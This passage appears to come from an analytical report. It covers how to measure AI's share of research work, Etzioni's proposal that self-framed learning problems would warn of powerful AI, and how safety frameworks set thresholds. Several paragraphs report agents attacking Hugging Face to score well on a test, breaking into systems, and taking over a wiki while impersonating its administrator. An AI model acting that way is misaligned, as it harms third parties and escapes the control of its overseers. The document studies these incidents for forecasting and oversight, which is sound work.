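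According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mostly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

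These findings are compatible with Claude leading 26% of the work if that 26% is mostly less important tasks. They are also a useful check because they concern the speed of progress, not just who did each task. But "well-specified tasks" are ones that people have already framed, so the estimate can't show whether AI had become better at finding new directions.

Surveying employees has its own problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that its staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticized the number of people surveyed, the coarseness of the questions and Anthropic's framing of the survey. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The Decoder reports another Anthropic staff survey, in which the median estimate was a fourfold gain in individual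 output. That can coexist with a twofold gain in the company's rate of progress, but the gap is a good reason not to use either figure as a measure of the other.

### Counting finished work

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's, so it doesn't rely on anyone's estimate of how much the AI contributed. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The increase is strong evidence that agents can now complete many more kinds of commercial work.

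People write the brief for every project. If the projects are the same, better briefs can't explain the increase, although better scaffolds may have contributed. But the index doesn't test whether an agent could have written the brief. A shop owner may know only that few visitors buy anything. Somebody has to work out whether the shop needs new photographs, lower prices or a faster website before anyone can write a clear brief for a freelancer.

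Researchers could measure this part by giving agents the shop owner's original complaint instead of the brief. If the success rate fell from 41% to 10%, the agents' framing dependence would be 31 percentage points. Human freelancers should attempt the same vague version, because some of them would fail too. The evaluators would also need a new standard of success, because the best response might be a faster website, which would fail if compared with a set of professional photographs.

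Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied what happens to code after somebody writes it. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that they had found increases of up to 180% in coding activity but only 30% in software releases. Downloads did not rise to match. One possible explanation is that there are too few problems worth solving with all the new code, which would make human problem selection the limiting factor.

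A much simpler explanation also fits. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The time per release falls to

0.64 + 0.36/2.8 ≈ 0.77

of its former length, which allows 30% more releases. Testing, review and waiting for approval could fill the other 64%, without any shortage of good ideas. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. The weak response of downloads fits a shortage of useful problems a little better, but users also have limited time to try new software.

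Researchers would have to follow individual changes to separate these explanations. If finished work piles up waiting for review, review is limiting progress. If teams release it quickly and nobody uses it, they probably chose the wrong problems. Counts of code, releases and downloads can show that something is limiting progress, but not which person or decision is responsible.

### Records that outsiders can use

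All these methods need records, and people often leave AI out of them. Caparelli Piochi lists studies that compared estimated use with disclosure. In one, covering 950,000 papers from 2023 and 2024, AI had helped with an estimated 9–16% of the papers, but fewer than 3% disclosed it. In a survey of 416 researchers, 37% had used AI for manuscripts and 14% had disclosed it. Journals add to the problem when they require the same checkbox disclosure for a corrected comma and an AI-generated hypothesis. People in these cases had reasons to understate the AI's part, whereas at Agents4Science they had an incentive to overstate it.

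Companies may have good records but keep them private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers advance faster. METR was still free to share its main conclusions, so the assessment is stronger evidence than the company's word alone. But readers can't check how METR weighed the evidence, and METR says that much of what it saw had more than one plausible interpretation.

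Access did not lead to full agreement either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Later judgements would be easier if, as King proposes, every scientific claim came with a machine-readable file that lists the evidence, the experiments and the reasons for choosing them, and distinguishes human from machine contributions. For problem framing, the file should also include the questions the team considered and dropped, with the name of the person or system that proposed each one.

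Such a record would allow small ablations inside a project that nobody can repeat. Researchers could give an AI only the information available on the date of a past decision and ask it what to do next. After a hundred such decisions, they could see how often its choices matched the team's. A different choice would not necessarily be worse, so they would have to try some of the options the team rejected to find out. The AI must also not have learned the project's outcome in training, so the researchers would need unpublished projects or a model trained before the results came out.

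## Whether machines framing their own problems would be a useful warning

An AI that chose research questions as well as an expert team would have taken over the part of research that people have mostly kept. The appearance of such an AI might be a good warning indicator, an observable event or trend meant to show in advance that much more powerful AI is near. Oren Etzioni, who said machines do only the "last mile" of machine learning, proposed it as an indicator.

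### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni made the proposal in a 2020 MIT Technology Review article, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because foul air harmed the birds before it harmed people. Etzioni wanted a similar early warning for superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities. Later that year he told Stanford HAI that he was tired of the speculative argument over whether such AI could arrive in five years or was a long way off, because nobody could prove anything.

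His own argument has four steps:

1. Success at a narrow task is weak evidence of general intelligence, because people frame the task and design the solution. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Etzioni called it "a human victory" for the team at DeepMind.
2. Machines barely learn for themselves. Adult penguins catch fish, chew them and put the pieces in their chicks' mouths, and nobody would say that the chicks are fishing. In the same way, people define the problem and the representation, and the machine only finds statistical patterns.
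3. A program that formulated its own learning problems would be a real departure. It would choose something to learn, label the data (attach the right answer to each example) and write the loss function (the rule that measures how wrong its answers are during training).
4. No program was close to this in 2020. If one managed it, people would still have "ample time" before human-level AI to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

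Etzioni illustrated the third step with a teenager who wants to drive. The teenager has a motive (independence from parents), makes a plan (lessons and weekend practice), sets a target (better parallel parking), labels each attempt ("The angle was wrong this time") and uses the instructor's advice.

His other canaries were cars that drive as well as people, AI doctors that do the whole job, and programs that hold a substantive conversation. He rejected the full Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person, because a machine that truly passed would already have reached human level. John Etchemendy, who interviewed him for Stanford HAI, thought automatic problem formulation was the best canary of all. *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* welcomed the idea as a middle path between treating the danger as immediate and dismissing it.

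The first two steps fit the history of expert systems and of BACON quite well. The fourth step is much weaker, because Etzioni didn't estimate how much time would pass between the canary and human-level AI, or explain why it should be a long time.

### What he said later

In 2020 Etzioni argued that moving an AI method from one narrow task to the next took years of human work. At the end of 2023 he told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the year's biggest surprise was "the emergence of general tools". Before then, he said, people had to redo everything from scratch for each application. He also described the new tools as something "you can talk to about anything", which comes close to saying that his conversation canary had collapsed.

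He did not conclude that superintelligence was near. In early 2026 he told GeekWire that AI agents were powerful but "still tools", and that they were some way from being reliable. An agent might save its user an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one.

That summer, several organizations disclosed that AI agents had broken into computer systems. In *Murphy's Law of AI*, Etzioni called the break-ins entirely predictable. He argued for limiting what an agent can access, since he thought better alignment (training AI to want the right things) would not prevent the next one. In October he debated the physicist Max Tegmark, who takes the danger of superintelligence much more seriously. *Where I agree with AI 'doomer' Max Tegmark* (Etzioni, 2026) reports that they disagreed about whether OpenAI's incident was caused by rogue AI or human error, but agreed that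 companies can't regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

People can limit access as a precaution without waiting for any warning sign. This makes Etzioni's 2026 position more practical than his 2020 one, in which off-switches and red lines could wait until a warning appeared.

### The reply to the 2020 article

A critic soon answered the article line by line but agreed with a surprising amount of it. The critic accepted that victories in games were weak evidence, that no AI had impressively framed its own learning problems, and that an AI doing so would be a real warning. The critic also thought this probably wouldn't happen within ten years.

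They disagreed mainly about timing. If the canary's collapse means that human-level AI is close, people may not have enough time to prepare. The critic compared Etzioni's position to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak begins, on the grounds that an outbreak always comes before a pandemic. Etzioni had also compared planning for unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite penalty justifies belief in God however improbable God is. The critic replied that people wear seat belts and insure their houses against risks of a few per cent or less, without needing an infinite penalty to justify it.

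Etzioni could answer that "close" might mean ten or fifteen years, and that this is plenty of time, but his case would then depend entirely on a number he never gave.

The critic's other main objection was to the penguins. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, needed little spoon-feeding, since its developers gave it a huge amount of internet text and trained it to predict the next word. The critic had human-level intelligence despite receiving far more spoon-feeding at school.

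The point about school is good, because needing teachers is clearly compatible with being intelligent. The point about GPT-2 is only half right, since people did plenty of framing for it. But they did that framing once for many tasks, and Etzioni's argument from narrow systems doesn't cover that case.

### A method for choosing warning signs

Etzioni picked his canaries by judgement. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to do it:

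1. Choose an event to watch for, and ask experts from many fields what currently stands in its way. Each obstacle becomes a milestone.
2. Have the experts draw a map with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on one would allow progress on the other.
3. Pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, and the bottlenecks that block the only route to something important. These are the canaries.

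For example, suppose the event is chatbots manipulating voters cheaply. People who run online political campaigns might report that voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Language specialists would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs, and a skill that makes several others possible would be worth monitoring.

Cremer and Whittlestone also tried the method on human-level AI, using interviews with 25 experts about the limits of machine learning. From their map, they identified three candidates: representations that separate a situation into reusable parts, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as another person's intentions. They drew the map themselves, without the group of experts the method calls for, and described the result as far from definitive.

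Problem formulation was not one of their three candidates, and it's not obvious where it would go on such a map. Choosing a good problem seems to need memory, abstract concepts and knowledge of a field, so it would have many incoming arrows and might appear late, which would make it a poor early warning. But an AI that could choose good problems in AI research might speed up progress on everything else. That would also give it many outgoing arrows and make it an important milestone, though one that comes with little notice.

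Cremer and Whittlestone preferred to set a low bar for what counts as a canary, since monitoring a few useless signs does less harm than missing a real one. A low bar is reasonable when the response is to watch more closely, but less so when the response is as disruptive as stopping the training of new models, because people who have disrupted their work for several false alarms may ignore the next one.

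### Etzioni's three criteria in late 2026

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to learn | Absolute Zero sets its own exercises and AutoMath picks open problems, but only of kinds that people supplied | Partly met |
| Label the data | Python supplies the answers to Absolute Zero's exercises, and R-Zero uses its own majority answers, which become less accurate over time | Met where a program can check the answer, partly met elsewhere |
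| Write the loss function | Eureka's reward functions usually beat specialists' own, but people wrote the measure of success it used to choose between them | Partly met |
| Do all three in a subject that nobody assigned | No clear public case | Unmet |

Labelling has changed the most. In 2020 people commonly labelled training data by hand, but machines can now produce enormous numbers of labels for mathematics and code. Machine labelling was probably never a good warning sign, though, because even a calculator can label a million sums correctly without understanding why anyone would want them.

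Writing the loss function is a better criterion because it requires some understanding of the goal. Eureka wrote reward functions, the nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning. But Etzioni's wording covers both writing a formula for a given goal and deciding what the goal should be, and the first is a much smaller achievement.

The most important criterion is whether machines choose what to learn, and people still make most of those choices. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, cites an OpenAI employee who said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments "as directed by humans". If so, machines now do far more than the final steps of this work, but people still decide its direction.

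A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give an agent a hospital's records and ask it to find something worth predicting, label the cases, choose a loss function and train a model. Data scientists would do the same, and doctors would judge all the proposals without knowing who had made them. A current agent could probably complete every step, but nobody knows how often the problems it chose would be worth solving, compared with the data scientists'.

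### How far a sign should move a forecast

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that powerful AI is near, meaning within five years. Suppose the sign appears 80% of the time when powerful AI is near, and 20% of the time when it isn't. Out of 1,000 such situations, powerful AI would be near in 100, and the sign would appear in 80 of them. It would also appear in 180 of the other 900. So when the sign appears, the chance that powerful AI is near is 80 out of 260, or about 31%.

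In general, if *p* is the forecaster's starting probability, *h* the chance of seeing the sign when powerful AI is near and *f* the chance of a false alarm, then

probability after the sign = *ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

The next table keeps the 10% starting point and changes the quality of the sign. All the rates are invented.

| Sign | Seen when powerful AI is near | Seen when it isn't | Probability if the sign appears | Probability if it doesn't |
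|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly good | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Many false alarms | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| Many missed warnings | 30% | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Strict definition | 40% | 5% | 47% | 7% |

If the sign produces many false alarms, its appearance hardly changes the forecast. When it often fails to appear before real danger, the forecast only falls from 10% to 9% in its absence, which is almost no reassurance. Missed warnings weaken Etzioni's argument more than false alarms do, because he argued that the danger stays hypothetical while the canaries are alive, meaning that the warning signs have not appeared.

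Where someone ends up also depends on how likely they thought the outcome was before seeing the sign. The fairly good sign would move a sceptic from 1% to about 4%, and would move someone who started at 50% up to 80%. Both would have responded correctly and would still disagree, so a canary can't settle the argument as cleanly as Etzioni hoped.

### Two canaries that collapsed decades ago

Nobody knows the true false-alarm rate, but AM and EURISKO allow a rough test of the indicator on past cases whose outcome is known. AM chose its own next task in 1976. EURISKO, which won its first tournament in 1981, comes closer to Etzioni's description. It decided which changes to a fleet to try, labelled them as better or worse by simulating battles, and revised some of the rules it used to judge its own ideas. A person watching for machines that formulate their own learning problems could reasonably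 have raised the alarm, but no breakthrough towards human-level AI followed in that decade or the next.

Etzioni described a similar history of disappointed hopes to Stanford HAI. In the 1950s, a program called the Logic Theorist proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the logical foundations of mathematics, and enthusiasts thought human-level intelligence must be close. Expert systems later raised similar hopes. Etzioni was warning against excitement about GPT-3, but the warning applies equally to canaries, because proving a theorem had also seemed to require real intelligence.

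AM and EURISKO can't supply a number for the table. One person wrote both programs, and EURISKO grew out of AM, so they are hardly two independent cases. They do suggest that the loose version of the indicator can raise false alarms. A stricter version could add some requirements:

- **The problem lies outside any subject that people assigned.** This excludes both programs, since Lenat gave AM its starting concepts and picked the game for EURISKO.
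- **The system can move to a new field without people preparing the concepts.** This excludes EURISKO, because Lenat entered the game's concepts by hand.
- **Nobody sorts the results during the run.** EURISKO fails because of Lenat's regular reviews, though AM's unguided runs would pass.
- **Specialists who don't know the source judge the problems worth solving.** Nobody tested either program this way.
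- **The share of good problems holds up as the system continues.** AM fails clearly, because its share of good concepts fell sharply as it ran.

A definition written after two failures can easily be made to exclude them, but its reasons for excluding them may be unrelated to why they failed. This objection applies least to the last requirement. AM stalled because it could not renew the heuristics and representation it depended on, and a system with the same weakness today would probably stall too.

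Absolute Zero and AutoMath would fail the requirement about assigned subjects, so the strict indicator has not been publicly observed. As the last row of the table shows, a strict definition makes the indicator more convincing when it appears but makes its absence less informative.

### Too little time

Even a perfectly reliable sign is useless if it comes too late. Suppose a system meets the strict definition three years before powerful AI arrives. If its developer takes six months to disclose this and experts argue for another year about whether it counts, 18 months remain. A safeguard that takes four years to develop, if begun at that point, would be finished two and a half years late. To finish on time, developers would have to start work on it a year before the sign appeared.

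Cremer and Whittlestone recognize that a warning sign is useful only if there is a delay before the event it warns of, but that some canary abilities could lead to very rapid progress. Problem formulation may well be one of these abilities, because a company could immediately apply it to AI research.

Some people in the industry evidently doubt there will be plenty of time. In July 2026, Democracy Now! reported on a letter whose signatories included senior employees at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI, because society "may need the option to buy time". Because they chose to sign, they may not be typical of their companies, but they are better placed than most people to judge how long preparations take.

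### Danger without the warning

Powerful AI might also arrive while people are still choosing the problems. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes a 1965 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion". Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. Good's machine could presumably choose problems too, but rapid improvement may not need that ability, because the goal "build a better AI" is already known. A person can state it once, and machines can then work on it for years. The amount of human framing per task would be tiny but never zero.

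Progress in 2026 has looked more like this than like Etzioni's canary. AI settled several famous mathematical questions that people had posed long before, and Claude came to lead much more of Anthropic's AI development work while people still set its tasks.

Machines can cause harm without choosing their own goals. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test. OpenAI's staff had chosen the models, designed the test, supplied the objective and removed some of the usual safeguards. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. It argues that OpenAI can add a rule against stealing the answers, but there will be other loopholes because "goals are always underspecified". In *An ethicist’s take*, the philosopher Trumbull (2026) concludes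 from the attack that people should decide in advance what agents may not use as a means, as well as whether the agents have the right goals.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the agents "rogue". Common Dreams quotes Khlaaf as saying that people were confusing autonomy with faulty reward functions on a task that the AI "was directed and given access to do". This is a fair description of how the incident began, but a capable system can still do serious damage when it pursues a badly framed goal. Anyone waiting for machines to set their own goals would have seen no warning in July.

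### Able to choose, but not allowed to

Autonomy is a design decision, as Feng, McDonald and Zhang argued, and developers can forbid a capable system to act without asking. A system could therefore be able to frame its own problems without anybody seeing it do so, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue more broadly, in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, that total automation is only one direction in which AI could develop, and that companies could choose instead to build systems that work with people and extend their abilities.

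If many companies followed that advice, AI systems might rarely choose their own problems, however good they were at it. Low observed autonomy would then be weak evidence of low ability. It would also be a mistake to infer high ability from high autonomy, since AM was completely free to choose its next task but had very little ability to keep choosing well.

Etzioni had drawn much the same distinction. According to the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy", and that expecting AI to pursue its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. That argument undermines the warning sign he later proposed. If a very intelligent machine can lack purposes of its own, people could build one without ever seeing it choose what to learn.

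Evaluators can make the warning more useful by testing whether a system can frame problems instead of waiting for it to do so. They can ask it to choose problems, in a setting where it can't act on them, and compare its choices with those of experts. The hospital test would do this. It would also show how quickly things could change, because a company can remove an approval step in an afternoon, and a system that already has the ability could then start using it.

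### Who reports the warning

Outsiders can't run such tests on a model they can't use. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, a 2026 interview study, two participants said one milestone would be companies keeping their models internal to gain a competitive edge in research. If that happens, the most important warning signs will appear inside the companies, and the public will depend on what the companies report.

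Companies have reasons to exaggerate, since news that their AI is starting to improve itself could attract investors. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report on how much AI had accelerated the company's progress, and that the report appeared shortly before a stock-market listing in which Anthropic hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. After the July attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning a period in which technology outgrows human abilities. Fortune (2026) notes that some people dismissed the attack as a marketing stunt.

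AI companies have reasons to keep quiet, since a warning can bring lawsuits, regulation and demands to stop. Moody (2026) describes on Techdirt how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, with some of them impersonating its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the audience and the moment, so discounting every claim won't correct for it. Statements that go against a company's interests deserve more weight. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that leading labs say self-improving AI is near, which could be salesmanship. Salesmanship is a less likely explanation when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites self-improvement as a reason to slow development down, as Newsroom America reports he did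 in September. Even that is not conclusive, because a slowdown that binds everybody can protect a company that is ahead.

### Thresholds and trends

Etzioni's canary is a threshold, since the bird is either alive or dead. A promise such as "we will stop if this happens" is easy to tie to a threshold, but a threshold provides no information until someone declares it crossed.

A trend is more informative than a single threshold. Anthropic's figure for the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. An observer checking only whether the share had passed 50% would have reported "not crossed" both times and missed the change. But trends are hard to extrapolate. If the share kept growing by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 50% in February 2027. If it kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached 50% before the end of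 September 2026. Two measurements can't show which curve is right, so measuring often matters more than choosing a curve carefully.

The researchers interviewed for the 2026 study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mostly suggested indicators that people can measure repeatedly. Coding ability was the most common concrete indicator, raised eight times, and several participants mentioned the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. Three mentioned productivity, including one who was looking for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. There is better data on these indicators than on problem formulation, but they mostly concern work that somebody has already framed.

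Developers' safety frameworks, which set out the abilities a company will test for and how it will respond, mostly use thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three kinds of ability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and has two levels, "high" and "critical". For self-improvement, a model is "high" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each one a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. It is "critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months.

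That framework has no separate threshold for problem formulation. A superhuman research scientist would presumably have to choose good problems, so the ability is included at the highest level, where it gives the least notice. The test based on speed would detect rapid progress even if people still chose every problem. This is the main case that Etzioni's canary would miss, though the test would detect it only after several months of acceleration.

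Thresholds also depend on somebody being able to tell whether a model has crossed them. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, reports that in August OpenAI could no longer rule out "critical" cyber abilities in one of its models. A framework needs a rule for such inconclusive results. According to Bilge, the Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had dismantled the team that made these judgements. Careful evaluators can also read the same evidence differently, as METR and Anthropic did when they disagreed over whether Anthropic's July models had passed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

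A company could combine the two approaches by measuring every month how well its AI formulates problems and committing in advance to a response at each of several levels. For instance, it might bring in outside evaluators when experts prefer the AI's choice of research question to a colleague's in 30% of blind comparisons, and at 50% require approval from outside the company for further training. The percentages would be partly arbitrary, but the 30% level would prompt action while people still chose most of the questions themselves.
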